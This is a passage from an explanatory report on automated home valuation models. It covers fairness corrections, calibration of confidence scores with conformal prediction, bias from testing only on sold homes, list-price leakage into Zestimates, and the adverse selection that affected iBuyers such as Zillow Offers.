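The simplest correction is to move each estimate farther from the average. With a shrinkage factor of 0.8, an assessor can multiply each estimate's distance from the $300,000 average by 1.25, so that $140,000 becomes $100,000 and $460,000 becomes $500,000. Assessments are then right on average at every price.

However, stretching magnifies the model's other errors. Suppose home values have a standard deviation of $150,000 and the model has an R² of 0.8. Stretching raises the model's typical error from about $67,000 to $75,000. It also introduces a new error, because the homes that the model now values at $100,000 are worth $140,000 on average. A lender sees the estimate before any price, so it would be better off with the original estimate.

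A partial correction is much cheaper. Stretching by 1.125 removes half the shrinkage and raises the typical error only to about $69,000.

Stretching adds much more error when the model explains little of the variation in prices. With an R² of 0.46, the average in Berry's counties, full stretching would raise the typical error from $110,000 to about $163,000, more than the $150,000 error from giving every home the average value. Stretching until assessments match sale prices would also overshoot slightly, because part of the apparent shrinkage comes from noise in sale prices.

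Smith and colleagues derive a formula for the trade-off. For two models with the same average estimate, and with variances measured as a share of the variance in prices,

change in fairness = ½ × (change in the variance of estimates − change in mean squared error)

Fairness here is the shrinkage factor k, calculated from the logarithms of assessments and prices. Stretching the estimates until k rises from 0.8 to 1 increases their variance by 0.45 and their squared error by 0.05. Better information can improve both fairness and accuracy by raising the variance of the estimates while lowering their error.

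To see how often this happens, Smith and colleagues built two linear models for each of 2,059 counties, one with three property features and the other with every feature available. The extra features changed both accuracy and fairness significantly in 908 counties, and improved both in all but one. However, the three-feature models were so crude that adding features could easily improve them.

In a harder test, Smith and colleagues trained random forests to predict sale prices from counties' actual assessments, with and without census data on neighborhoods. The census data included income and education but not race. Of 1,619 counties, 229 improved significantly in both accuracy and fairness, 9 improved in one and got worse in the other, and the rest showed no significant change in both. Adding the census data tended to lower the values of cheap homes and raise those of expensive ones. Values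 also fell, on average, in neighborhoods where more than about 30 percent of residents were Black. So free data can reduce shrinkage without reducing accuracy, but in most counties the gain was too small to detect.

Appeals, which take place outside the model, can also make assessments more accurate but less fair. Between 2021 and 2023, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes in Cook County appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal may correct a real error, but if mostly expensive homes get corrections, assessments become more regressive overall.

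Smith and colleagues also suggest that governments consider setting a home's assessment equal to its sale price when it sells. This would remove the error for that home but not for its unsold neighbors. The Cook County Assessor's Office refuses to do this because it would mean treating recently sold homes differently from the rest and would make the office's assessments look more accurate in tests than they are.

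None of these experiments covers the markets with the fewest sales. Smith and colleagues excluded counties with fewer than 100 sales over the six years, and caution that their methods may work less well where sales are few. They suggest that such counties share data or leave assessment to the state. Pooling sales across townships made Cook County's model more accurate, but those townships belong to one metropolitan area. A remote county may have too few sales of its own to check whether sales from elsewhere predict its prices well.

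## Whether a model's stated confidence holds in every area

A large error in a thin market does less harm if the model's stated uncertainty is accurate, because a lender who knows that an estimate could easily be 25 percent off can lend less or order an appraisal. But stated uncertainty can be accurate on average and still be far too low where few homes sell.

### How providers build a confidence score

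If errors follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of sale prices should fall within one forecast standard deviation (FSD) of the estimate. In *Metrics Matter*, Gordon (2005) adds that about 80 percent should fall within 1.28 FSDs and 90 percent within 1.65. Gordon worked at Freddie Mac, whose model gave a high confidence score when the FSD was 13 percent or less, a medium score up to 20 percent and a low score above that.

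Other providers used their own scales, such as ICE's score of 100 minus the FSD. Gordon complained that some scores were based instead on things like the number of local properties used, which doesn't necessarily reflect the model's accuracy.

American providers are moving to a common scale. MISMO (2026) announced in April that its Common Confidence Score had become a final standard, after six companies, including ICE, Clear Capital and Veros, implemented it. According to the mortgage newsletter Chrisman Commentary (2026), the score is the probability that an estimate is within 10 percent of true market value. If errors follow a bell curve, the old and new scales compare as follows.

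| FSD | 100 minus FSD | Probability of being within 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 95% |
| 10% | 90 | 68% |
| 13% | 87 | 56% |
| 20% | 80 | 38% |

A score of 80 on the old scale means that the estimate will probably be more than 10 percent off, even though the score sounds reassuring. The new scale makes this clear, but the reliability of its scores still depends on the method used to calculate them.

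In an error-based method, the provider groups the model's earlier valuations by area, property type or some raw score, and applies the typical error in each group to new homes in that group. In a 2023 letter on the AVM rule proposed in the Federal Register, the testing company AVMetrics suggested using the share of estimates within 10 percent of the sale price over the last six months in a ZIP code or metropolitan area. It considered this measure reliable with 200 to 300 recent sales. If the true share is 70 percent, the share in a sample of 250 sales will usually be within 6 percentage points of it, but the share in a sample of 20 could be off by 20 points. A provider with only 20 local sales can accept that noise or widen the area, but a wider area may include many homes that are easier to value, which would make the local estimates look more accurate than they are.

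A model-based method calculates the range from the model itself, as with the regression formula for prediction error or the growing variance of a Gaussian process. It can give an unusual home a wide range even if the provider has no record of errors on similar homes, but the range is wrong if the model's assumptions are wrong. The regression interval for the 400-square-meter house excluded every other model's estimate.

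The glossary in Clear Capital's *AVM Testing* says that a confidence score typically reflects how closely several models agree on a property's value, and that the company works to keep its own score aligned with accuracy. That work matters because agreement between models does not measure price noise. For the ten run-down and renovated homes with identical records, good models would all agree on $300,000 and be wrong by $100,000 on every home.

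Krause, Martin and Fix (2020), in *Uncertainty in automated valuation models*, compared model-based intervals with intervals built from past errors, using a large set of home sales from King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. They judged the intervals by calibration and by efficiency, meaning how narrow they were. The model-based intervals did better except at the highest confidence levels. An interval meant to contain nearly every price has to allow for rare, very large errors, such as those caused by bad records, and a list of past errors may capture these better than a model does. The size of the difference depended on the type of model, how the analysts divided the county and which sales they filtered out, so the result may not carry over to rural markets.

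### How a correct average can hide a thin market

Suppose a tester checks a model's 90 percent prediction intervals on 1,000 sales. The intervals contain 874 of 950 prices in active markets (92 percent) but only 26 of 50 in thin markets (52 percent). Overall, they contain 900 of the 1,000 prices, which is exactly 90 percent.

A model's 90 percent intervals could have 92 percent coverage in active markets and 52 percent in thin ones simply because the model gives every home the same forecast standard deviation (FSD). If the stated FSD is 10 percent, each interval extends 16.5 percent either side of the estimate. Assuming errors follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation would be about 9.4 percent in active markets and about 23 percent in thin ones. A lender who subtracts two FSDs and lends 80 percent of the estimate would expect a 2 percent chance that the home is worth less than the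 loan. In the thin markets, the chance would be nearly 20 percent.

Gordon recommends that lenders check whether about 68 percent of prices fall within one FSD of the estimate. Gordon writes that an advantage of this test is that it combines homes with different FSDs into a single measure. But the model in the example would pass, because the 50 thin-market homes hardly affect the total.

Gordon's version for score bands is also lenient because it applies the highest FSD in the band, 13 percent, to all high-confidence estimates. It checks whether at least 68 percent of them are within that limit of the price. If the model assigned all these homes an FSD of 8 percent and the true figure was 12 percent, about 72 percent of the estimates would be within the limit and the model would pass.

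### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of turning past errors into intervals with a mathematical guarantee. The split version, which is the simplest to run, has five steps:

1. Divide past sales at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the model to the training set only.
3. Estimate the value of each calibration home and record the absolute error, the distance between the estimate and the sale price.
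4. Sort the n calibration errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where 1 − α is the desired coverage. Call this error q.
5. For a new home, give the interval from the estimate minus q to the estimate plus q.

With 99 calibration sales and a target of 90 percent, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is $60,000, every home's interval extends $60,000 above and below its estimate.

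The guarantee comes from counting. Together with the new home's error, which nobody knows yet, there are 100 errors. If the new home is no different in kind from the calibration homes, its error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the price falls inside the interval. In general,

1 − α ≤ probability that the interval contains the price ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

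where the upper limit also requires that no two errors be exactly equal. Errors need not follow a bell curve, and the model need not be any good. A bad model simply gets wide intervals.

The guarantee requires the new home and the calibration homes to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the joint probability of the data. Independent random draws from one population are exchangeable. The new home is not exchangeable with the calibration homes if prices rise by 10 percent between the last calibration sale and the valuation, or if it is a farmhouse and the calibration sales all come from a city.

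The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and coverage from a single small set can be well below that average. With 99 calibration sales, the true coverage of a 90 percent interval will usually be between 83 and 95 percent. With nine, q is the largest of the nine errors, and the true coverage could easily be anywhere from 66 percent to nearly 100. With eight, the rule requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the only interval that keeps the guarantee is infinitely wide.

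### Why no method can promise coverage for every home

A lender would prefer a guarantee that the stated confidence holds for a particular home, given its exact location, size and age, rather than on average over all homes. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Lei and Wasserman that only infinitely wide intervals can provide such a guarantee, unless the method makes further assumptions about how prices arise.

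Suppose a model has data on 1,000 sales, and a small group of homes around one farmhouse makes up 1 in 100,000 of the market. There is a 99 percent chance that none of the 1,000 sales came from this group. The data would then look the same whether homes in the group sell for about $200,000 or about $20 million, so a method that guarantees 90 percent coverage for this group, whatever the true prices are, must allow for every possible price. The problem is worse for smaller groups, and worst for a single exact combination of location and size.

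Coverage within larger groups is possible if each group has enough sales. Analysts therefore have to choose which groups matter or assume that the size of errors changes gradually from one home to the next.

### Calibrating by group, by distance and by quantile

The direct approach is to rank the errors separately in each group, such as a district or a property type, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. The coverage guarantee then holds within each group, provided that the homes in it are exchangeable. But this requires separate calibration sales for each group, and at 90 percent coverage, fewer than nine sales are too few to produce a finite interval. Coverage can also still vary within a group, as when one rural county contains both a market town and remote farms.

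Spatial weighting avoids fixed boundaries. It counts calibration errors near the new home more heavily, with a weight such as

w = exp(−d²/η)

where d is the distance to the calibration home and η sets how fast the weight falls. Hjort and colleagues chose η for Oslo so that the weight halves at 800 meters. In open country, the same setting would fail. If the nearest calibration sale to a farmhouse is 5 kilometers away and the next is 6, the nearest gets more than 99.99 percent of the weight, so the interval depends almost entirely on how wrong the model was about one neighbor. A simpler version counts all errors within a fixed radius equally and widens the radius if it contains no sales. That avoids the failure in a city, but in the countryside the first widening that finds a sale may find only one.

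With conformalized quantile regression, the model learns how wide each interval should be. The analyst trains one model to predict the 5th percentile of price for a home with given features and another to predict the 95th. Training the second model weights each dollar of underprediction 19 times as heavily as each dollar of overprediction, which pushes the prediction up until only about 5 percent of prices exceed it. The analyst then calibrates the intervals by measuring how far each held-out price lies outside its interval, counting distances for prices inside as negative, and widening or narrowing every interval by the same amount at each end to reach the intended overall coverage.

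The calibration step makes a large difference. Bastos and Paquette (2024), in *On the uncertainty of real estate price predictions*, used 8,249 homes that sold in San Francisco between 2020 and 2023. Before calibration, the 90 percent intervals from their quantile models contained only 78 percent of prices. After calibration, the intervals contained 90 percent of prices, and their median width grew from 45 to 62 percent of the sale price. Both figures are averages over 100 random divisions of the data. Coverage was less even across homes of different sizes.

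| Homes | Coverage of 90 percent intervals | Median width, share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 93% | 64% |
| Middle third | 92% | 59% |
| Largest third | 85% | 64% |

Prices of the largest homes fell outside their predicted intervals about twice as often as prices of the smallest ones, even though the two groups had equally wide intervals relative to price. Bastos and Paquette note that separate models for each kind of home could fix this, but there may be too few sales to train them. Buildings from before 1900, for example, made up less than 5 percent of their data.

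Quantile regression calibrates on all homes together, so a small group does not need enough calibration sales of its own. But where training sales are sparse, they provide little evidence of how widely prices vary, and the intervals depend more on the model's mathematical form. In a tree-based quantile model, for example, intervals stop changing with floor area beyond the largest home in the training data, just as tree-based estimates do. The calibration step cannot correct this because it widens or narrows every home's interval by the same amount.

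### Sixteen combinations in Oslo

Hjort and colleagues tested these methods on 26,362 apartment sales in Oslo from 2016 and 2017. The data came from Eiendomsverdi, a Norwegian company that also employed Hjort. They divided the sales at random into equal sets for training, calibration and testing, and averaged the results over 30 repetitions. Their boosted trees valued 71 percent of apartments within 10 percent of the sale price and 93.8 percent within 20 percent.

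They combined four ways of scoring an error with four ways of calibrating. The scores were:

- the absolute error
- the absolute error divided by the estimate, so that intervals widen with price
- the absolute error divided by a prediction of its size, from a simple regression on floor area and month
- the distance outside a quantile regression interval

They calibrated each score in four ways: on the whole city, separately for each city district, with the weights that halve at 800 meters, and on all sales within 1 kilometer.

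Overall coverage was close to 90 percent for all 16 combinations. This was nearly certain in advance because dividing sales at random makes the three sets exchangeable. The combinations differed in interval width and in how evenly they covered the city. Dividing errors by the estimate gave the narrowest intervals, with a median width of about 32 percent of the sale price. Plain absolute errors with citywide calibration gave the widest intervals and generally the least even coverage. An interval of fixed width in kroner is too wide for a cheap apartment and too narrow for an expensive one, and average prices ranged from about 3 million kroner in the eastern districts to more than 5 million in the northwest.

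Calibrating absolute errors locally helped considerably. When Hjort and colleagues measured coverage by district, district calibration gave the most even results, as expected, because they calibrated and tested on the same boundaries. The two distance-based methods did better when coverage was measured on a fine grid. With simulated prices, citywide calibration of absolute errors was good enough if the noise was the same everywhere, but districts were too coarse if the noise changed sharply over short distances.

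Quantile regression was the best choice overall. Even with citywide calibration, its intervals contained the sale price at fairly similar rates in different parts of the city, and local calibration barely improved this. The quantile models had already used location and other features to learn where prices vary most, so local calibration had little left to correct. *House Price Prediction with Confidence* (Hjort, 2022), an earlier comparison using 29,993 Oslo sales, also found that quantile regression gave narrower intervals than ordinary split conformal prediction.

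The bell curve fit the errors less well. If errors followed a bell curve and 71 percent of estimates were within 10 percent of the price, only 3.4 percent should have been more than 20 percent off, but 6.2 percent were. A mixture of apartments that are easy and difficult to value could explain the excess, even if the errors for each kind follow a bell curve. Still, a lender who used a single FSD for the whole city would see nearly twice as many large errors as expected.

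Oslo is close to the easiest possible test of local coverage. More than 90 percent of the apartments were 100 square meters or smaller. The average apartment shared its address with about 20 others, so a random split would often have put apartments from one building in the training, calibration and test sets. The search within 1 kilometer rarely found nothing. The split also ignored dates, so the calibration set included sales from after the ones being tested, which no lender could have. The results support quantile regression for a dense city in a fairly stable period, but they do not show how any of these methods performs on a house with no recent sales nearby.

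### Norwegian municipalities with few sales

*Clustered Conformal Prediction for the Housing Market* (Hjort, Williams and Pensar, 2024) used 84,975 sales from 2015 in 286 Norwegian municipalities. Oslo had 18,028 of the sales, while 167 municipalities had fewer than 100 and the lowest count was 10. Calibrating on the whole country ignores differences between municipalities, but calibrating each one separately leaves many with too few errors to rank.

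The compromise is to group municipalities where the model makes errors of similar size, even if they are far apart. Two university towns at opposite ends of the country might have similar housing markets, for example. The method summarizes each municipality's errors by a few percentiles, clusters municipalities with similar percentiles, and pools the errors within each cluster to set the width of the intervals. It uses some of the calibration sales to form the clusters and the rest to set the widths. Municipalities with fewer than 10 sales available for this get the national width instead.

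Pooling weakens the guarantee. Coverage in each municipality is at least

1 − α − ε

where ε is the largest gap between the error distributions of any two municipalities in the cluster. To measure the gap, take the share of errors below some amount in each municipality, find the difference between the two shares, and look for the amount that makes this difference largest. If 60 percent of errors are below $40,000 in one municipality and 50 percent in another, the gap is at least 0.1, so a 90 percent interval might cover only 80 percent of prices.

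This guarantee is of little use in the smallest municipalities. Two with identical markets but only 25 recorded errors each would typically show a gap of about 0.2 by chance, which would reduce the guaranteed coverage to about 70 percent. With so few recorded errors, the method may also put a municipality in the wrong cluster.

In practice, using 20 clusters still brought coverage closer to 90 percent than national or separate calibration did, especially in the municipalities with the fewest sales. Grouping by geographic distance worked less well. In the largest cities, clustered intervals were slightly less consistent than separately calibrated ones, as one would expect, since those cities have thousands of sales of their own. The best number of clusters was usually between 10 and 20, but two standard rules for choosing it gave between 2 and 4, so an analyst who followed them would have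 lost some of the benefit.

Quantile regression again needed clustering the least. Its average gap between actual and intended coverage was roughly 8 to 9 percentage points per municipality, and clustering reduced it only a little. Much of that gap may come from the small test samples. Hjort and colleagues used a quarter of the sales for testing, so a municipality with 40 sales had about 10 test homes. In a sample of 10, the coverage of even perfectly calibrated 90 percent intervals would differ from 90 percent by about 7 points on average. The test therefore shows that some methods do better than others in small municipalities, but not how well calibrated the best one is.

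It also split the data at random. Every municipality in the test had sales from the same year available for training or calibration, unlike a place where nothing has sold.

### Reweighting for a different population

An analyst who knows how the homes to be valued differ from the calibration sales can weight the calibration errors to correct for the difference. If rural houses make up 5 percent of the sales but 20 percent of the homes in a lender's portfolio, the analyst gives each rural error a weight of 4 and every other error a weight of about 0.84. Hjort and colleagues cite a version of conformal prediction by Tibshirani and others that restores the coverage guarantee this way.

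To use it, the analyst must know how much more or less common each combination of features is in the portfolio than among the sales. Homes with the same recorded features must also have the same distribution of prices in both populations. Finally, every kind of home in the portfolio must appear among the sales, because if no farmhouses have sold, for example, the analyst has no farmhouse errors to give more weight.

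Even when these conditions hold, the method corrects only average coverage. If half the portfolio is in active markets, where the model's typical error is 9.4 percent, and half is in thin ones, where it is 23 percent, the original intervals would cover 72 percent of prices. Reweighting would widen them from 16.5 to about 30 percent either side of the estimate and bring overall coverage back to 90 percent. But coverage would be almost 100 percent in active markets and only 80 percent in thin ones.

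### Training a second model to predict the errors

In 2024, Pollestad, Næss and Oust proposed a different way to find uncertain valuations, which AI Singapore's *Avoiding Costly Mistakes with Uncertainty Quantification for Algorithmic Home Valuations* (2025) explains. The analyst first uses cross-validation to estimate the value of every sold home with a model that was not trained on that home. The analyst then trains a second model to predict the absolute size of the errors from each home's features and estimated value. The second model ignores the direction of the errors because a good valuation model should already have removed any predictable tendency to value certain homes too high or too low.

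The analyst can train this second model to rank homes from most to least certain instead of predicting each error exactly. A correct ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between two homes, and *Harnessing uncertainty* (Pollestad and Oust, 2025) applies such estimates to bidding. A lender needs more than a ranking, because halving every predicted error would leave the order unchanged but make every interval much too narrow. The analyst can correct the widths by dividing each calibration error by its predicted size and applying conformal prediction to the results, as Hjort and colleagues did with their third score in Oslo.

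AI Singapore gives the example of two homes that a model values at $500,000. Several homes nearly identical to the first have sold for about that price. For the second, the model has only sales of smaller homes at $400,000 and larger ones at $600,000, so it estimates a value in between. The second estimate is riskier, but a separate model that learns from the first model's errors could easily miss this. If no similar home has sold, it has no similar error to learn from and must extrapolate too. Giving it a direct measure of how much each home differs from those in the training data might help.

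### A test for commercial scores

None of these studies tested a commercial provider's confidence score. MISMO said when it announced the Common Confidence Score in August 2025 that the standard would promote consistent validation. Veros, which sells one of the scores, has told users to verify that a provider's score meets the standard's definition before relying on it. AVMetrics believes that many users do not validate their AVMs adequately and that few lenders have the data or staff to do so.

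The European AVM Alliance wants test reports to break results down by relevant categories such as property type, area and price range. But those tables need only give the number of cases and the shares of estimates within 10, 15 and 20 percent of the benchmark, so a provider could meet the minimum without showing whether its stated forecast standard deviations (FSDs) were right in any category.

A convincing test would start with a definition of thin markets, fixed before anyone sees the results. Testers could group homes by the number of similar sales within a set distance over the previous year: none, one to four, five to twenty, or more than twenty. Every provider would value the same homes and state its confidence before the sale price, and preferably the asking price, became available. Testers would compare stated and actual accuracy within each group. Among homes with no similar sales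 and a confidence score near 70, about 70 percent of estimates should be within 10 percent of the sale price. Testers would also record the share of each provider's estimates that fell within that range in every group.

The test would need roughly 900 sales for each combination of group and score to measure a share of about 70 percent to within 3 points. No remote county has that many, so testers would have to pool sales from similar thin markets across the country. AVMetrics already asks providers to value 750,000 to 1.2 million homes per quarter in blind tests and gets the estimates back within 48 hours. If only 1 percent of those homes were in the thinnest group, testers would have at least 7,500 per quarter, enough to check several score levels.

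Testers would also have to account for the Common Confidence Score referring to true market value, while the test would use sale prices. If transaction noise is as large as Francke estimates, even perfect estimates of market value would have a PPE10 of only about 85 percent, so a score of 95 could be correct for market value and still fail the test. Testers could avoid this by asking providers for the probability that an estimate is within 10 percent of the sale price.

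## What tests on sold homes reveal about homes that have not sold

Every accuracy figure so far comes from homes that sold, because only a sale produces a price to compare with the estimate. Few homes sell in any one year. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, followed about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh on the listing site Zillow. Over 21 months, owners put about 43,500 of them, or 5 percent, on the market. Only 73 percent of the Boston listings they analyzed and 79 percent of the Pittsburgh ones ended in a sale, and many Austin prices stayed private because Texas does not require disclosure. More than 95 percent of the homes therefore had no public sale price from that period to compare with their estimates.

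### Why the homes that sell are different

Suppose renovated homes are worth $330,000 and otherwise identical ones $300,000, and the records do not show which homes are renovated. If owners tend to renovate before selling, 80 percent of sold homes might be renovated but only 20 percent of all homes. A model trained on the sales would value every home at $324,000, the average for sold homes, so a test on sold homes would show no bias. But the average home is worth only $306,000, so the model would overvalue the housing stock by about 6 percent.

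Fu and colleagues found some evidence of this pattern. Homes with low estimates just before listing seemed to have strengths missing from Zillow's data, and the researchers suggest recent renovation as an example. But the evidence disappeared when they looked only at the month before and the month after each change to Zillow's algorithm.

Owners also choose whether to accept a price. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) reports that only about 70 percent of listings in five American markets led to a sale within a year. If two identical homes attract best offers of $290,000 and $310,000, and both owners hold out for $300,000, only the higher price enters the records. Selection can also lower recorded prices. An owner who can no longer maintain a house may sell it in poor condition, so its price would understate what the neighbors' homes are worth.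 The direction of the bias could therefore differ between markets.

### What a listing price gives away

Zillow and its competitor Redfin publish separate median errors for listed and unlisted homes. Firks (2026), in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, quotes Zillow's figures from August 2026. Redfin gives its error for listed homes, and Real Estate Witch's *Redfin vs. Zillow Estimate* has an older figure for unlisted ones.

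| Site | Listed homes | Unlisted homes |
|---|---|---|
| Zillow | 1.78% (August 2026) | 7.20% (August 2026) |
| Redfin | 1.96% (undated) | 7.38% (June 2025) |

The errors on listed homes are suspiciously small. If transaction noise is as large as Francke estimates, even a perfect model would have a median error of nearly 5 percent and a PPE10 of about 85 percent. Yet Zillow's PPE10 for listed homes in the Chicago area is 96 percent. A model can beat those limits only if it has information about the particular sale, and the list price provides such information.

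According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, the company's home value estimate, the Zestimate, takes the list price into account once a home is on the market. Firks, an Illinois real estate agent, says Zillow measures accuracy using the last Zestimate shown before the seller accepts an offer. Suppose the Zestimate is $300,000, the owner lists the home at $330,000, the Zestimate rises to $327,000 and the home sells for $325,000. The recorded error is 0.6 percent, although the Zestimate was 7.7 percent too low before the owner listed the home.

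In Fu and colleagues' data, the average Zestimate was higher after listing than before, by 11 percent in Pittsburgh, 7 percent in Austin and 6 percent in Boston. Part of the increase may reflect better information, because agents update a home's recorded features when they list it. Either way, the model's error on listed homes is a poor guide to how well it would value a home for a refinancing or a tax bill, when there is no list price.

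Zillow's error rate for unlisted homes is more relevant, and it has not improved. Zillow reported 6.9 percent in March 2022, 7.06 percent in June 2025 and 7.20 percent in August 2026, although the mix of homes sold may have changed. This rate also comes from comparing estimates with sale prices, so it covers only homes that eventually sold.

Some homes also have no estimate to test. Zillow has data on more than 125 million homes and publishes Zestimates for a little over 110 million. It leaves out homes with unreliable data, homes whose estimates are too uncertain, and some homes in areas with few recent sales. Fu and colleagues found that Zillow was more likely to remove a Zestimate that was far from the list price. If the published errors cover only homes with a visible Zestimate, they leave out some of the largest errors.

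### Fixing the estimate before the listing appears

Hiding the sale price from a model is not enough for a blind test, because the list price reveals most of it. A stricter test has three steps:

1. The provider values every home in an area on a fixed date, and the tester stores the estimates.
2. The tester waits for some of the homes to be listed and sold.
3. The tester compares each sale price with the last estimate stored before the listing appeared, adjusted for the change in local prices since then.

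Without the adjustment, a home valued correctly in January would look undervalued in June if prices had risen by 3 percent. Regular valuations, perhaps monthly, keep the adjustment small.

The tester has to store the estimates as the provider issued them. Zillow shows up to ten years of past Zestimates for each home, but it sometimes recalculates them with a newer model. Zillow says these recalculations use only information available at the time. Even so, a tester who relied on them would be scoring the newer model on old data rather than the estimates that buyers and lenders saw.

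Blind testing prevents the list price from leaking into the estimate, but it still covers only homes whose owners decided to sell.

### When owners choose which offers to accept

Selection is more costly for a company that buys homes at prices based on its own estimates. Suppose its estimates are right on average, with a typical error of 10 percent, and it offers exactly what it estimates. Two owners have homes worth $300,000 each. One accepts an offer of $330,000, and the other refuses an offer of $270,000. The offers were right on average, but the company overpaid by $30,000 for the only home it bought, a problem economists call adverse selection.

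If errors follow a bell curve and owners know what their homes are worth, owners accept half the offers, and the company overpays for those homes by an average of 8 percent. Lower offers alone cannot make the purchases profitable, because an owner who knows what the home is worth and is in no hurry refuses anything less. The company needs owners who will take less in return for a quick, certain sale. The table assumes owners will give up 6 percent of their home's value for such a sale and the company offers 5 percent below its estimate.

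| Typical error | Offers accepted | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 63% | 3.2% below value |
| 5% | 58% | 1.6% below value |
| 10% | 54% | 2.4% above value |
| 20% | 52% | 10.3% above value |

The company breaks even at a typical error of about 7 percent, before any costs. Real owners misjudge their homes' values too. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, cite older studies that put owners' errors at 5 to 16 percent. An owner who doesn't know that an offer is too low may accept it, so actual losses should be smaller than in the table. But owners know about a leaking roof or a noisy neighbor, the things a model is most likely to miss.

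### The homes that algorithmic buyers avoided

Instant buyers, or iBuyers, are companies that use an AVM to make cash offers on homes within hours, then resell the homes they buy. Zhang, Lu and Gui note in *iBuyer vs Agent* that these companies rely on what sellers tell them about the property because they have no time for a thorough inspection. Buchak and colleagues studied more than 6,000 purchases and sales made between 2013 and 2018 by five iBuyers, including Opendoor and Zillow, in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta.

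iBuyers paid about 3.6 percent less than other buyers paid for similar homes, or $9,000 on an average house, and resold them for about 1.6 percent more than other sellers received. A radio report by Vanek Smith and Ma (2021), *iBuyers use data to buy houses and turn a profit*, described them as adding a coat of paint before reselling. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers' listings mentioned renovations less often than ordinary sellers' did, so the profit came mainly from the price that owners would accept for speed.

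To find out which homes are hard to value, Buchak and colleagues fitted a hedonic model to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, and used the homes' features to predict the size of its errors. In the markets they entered, iBuyers bought no homes from the quarter with the largest predicted errors. A home with a predicted error 10 points larger was about 0.8 percentage points less likely to go to an iBuyer, when iBuyers' average share of purchases was only 0.6 percent. iBuyers earned their lowest returns on the harder-to-price homes they did buy, which is consistent with adverse selection.

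Recorded features and local price trends explained over 80 percent of the variation in prices for iBuyers' transactions, compared with 68 percent for other transactions. Buchak and colleagues take this as evidence that other buyers used information missing from the records. The gap may be exaggerated, because they estimated a separate price level for each ZIP code in each quarter, and with so few iBuyer transactions, some of those levels would have fitted chance variation. But even without those price levels, features explained roughly 50 percent of the variation for iBuyers' transactions, compared with 40 percent for others.

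iBuyers also avoided homes that were likely to sell slowly. An empty house costs money to maintain, so they might have stayed away from such homes even with perfect estimates. In a simulated market that Buchak and colleagues matched to the data, iBuyers' share of sales fell from about 5 percent to just above 1 percent if they could not tell good homes from bad ones with the same basic features. Perfect technology raised their share only to about 20 percent. Better valuation would therefore help, but it would not make instant offers practical for most homes. The owners who would find it hardest to sell in the ordinary way are also the least likely to get an instant offer.

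A buyer could apply the same caution to individual homes. Suppose the typical valuation error is 3 percent for half the homes in a market and 20 percent for the other half. Under the assumptions in the table, a company that made offers on all of them would pay about 2.9 percent more than they were worth, while one that skipped the half with the larger error would pay 3.2 percent less.

Pollestad and Oust simulated this kind of filtering with more than 50,000 apartment sales in Oslo from 2016 to 2022. They compared three ways of choosing which apartments to bid on: at random, by human evaluation of the model's estimates, and by a computed measure of each estimate's uncertainty. The computed measure identified uncertain estimates better than human evaluation did, and it produced higher potential profit margins and a higher rate of successful purchases. The results held for different models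 and sample sizes. But all the apartments had sold, and a simulation has to assume which bids their owners would have accepted. Oslo also has many similar apartments, so the result may not apply to a market with few sales for fitting the uncertainty measure.

### What went wrong at Zillow Offers

Zillow announced in November 2021 that it was closing Zillow Offers, its instant-buying program. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter of that year, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. The company explained that home prices had proved much harder to forecast than it had anticipated.

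An iBuyer has to predict what a home will sell for later, and tests against current sale prices do not measure how well it does this. In Buchak and colleagues' data, iBuyers resold about half their homes within three months and three-quarters within six. If a company expects prices to rise by 2 percent a month and they stay flat instead, after three months every home is worth about 6 percent less than expected. That is more than the 5 percent gross spread iBuyers typically earned between buying and selling. Buying more homes does not average out the error, because it is in the same direction for every home.

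American home prices were still rising in late 2021, but more slowly than in the spring. A slowdown that the forecasts missed could have caused large losses without prices falling. This explanation also fits the timing, because adverse selection alone should have reduced profits every quarter rather than causing a sudden write-down.

Adverse selection probably made the losses worse. In Buchak and colleagues' simulations, iBuyers struggle when homes sell very quickly, because owners of good homes have little reason to accept a discount for speed. Homes were selling that quickly in much of the United States in 2021. Once price growth began to slow, owners who noticed before Zillow's model adjusted would have been especially keen to accept Zillow's offers. Buchak and colleagues' data ended in 2018, so they cannot show how much of the 2021 loss came from each cause.

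The offers that owners refused could help separate the causes, because many of those owners must later have sold to someone else. If Zillow's forecast was too high across the market, its refused offers should also have been too high compared with the later prices, though by less than the accepted ones. If adverse selection was the main problem, the refused offers should have been too low. A researcher would need Zillow's records of both kinds of offer to test this.

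### When estimates change the prices used to judge them

A published estimate can also affect the sale price later used to test it. Fu and colleagues measured this effect using three changes that Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019, which suddenly altered many Zestimates for reasons unrelated to the homes. A 1 percent higher Zestimate before listing raised the list price by 0.73 percent. After listing, a 1 percent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08 percent for a given list price. Malik and Manzoor found a larger effect on sale prices, about $1,500 for every $10,000 added to the Zestimate.

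A model looks more accurate than it is if its published estimates influence sale prices even slightly. Suppose a home would sell for $300,000 if nobody saw an estimate, and the model publishes $330,000. If the estimate moves the sale price 15 percent of the way toward $330,000, the home sells for $304,500, and the measured error is 8.4 percent instead of 10. Blind testing doesn't prevent this, because the owner may have seen the estimate before choosing a list price. If sale prices fully followed the increase in list prices that Fu and colleagues found, the measured error in this example would be about 3 percent. Fu and colleagues did not establish that sale prices follow so closely, although list and sale prices move almost in proportion in their data.

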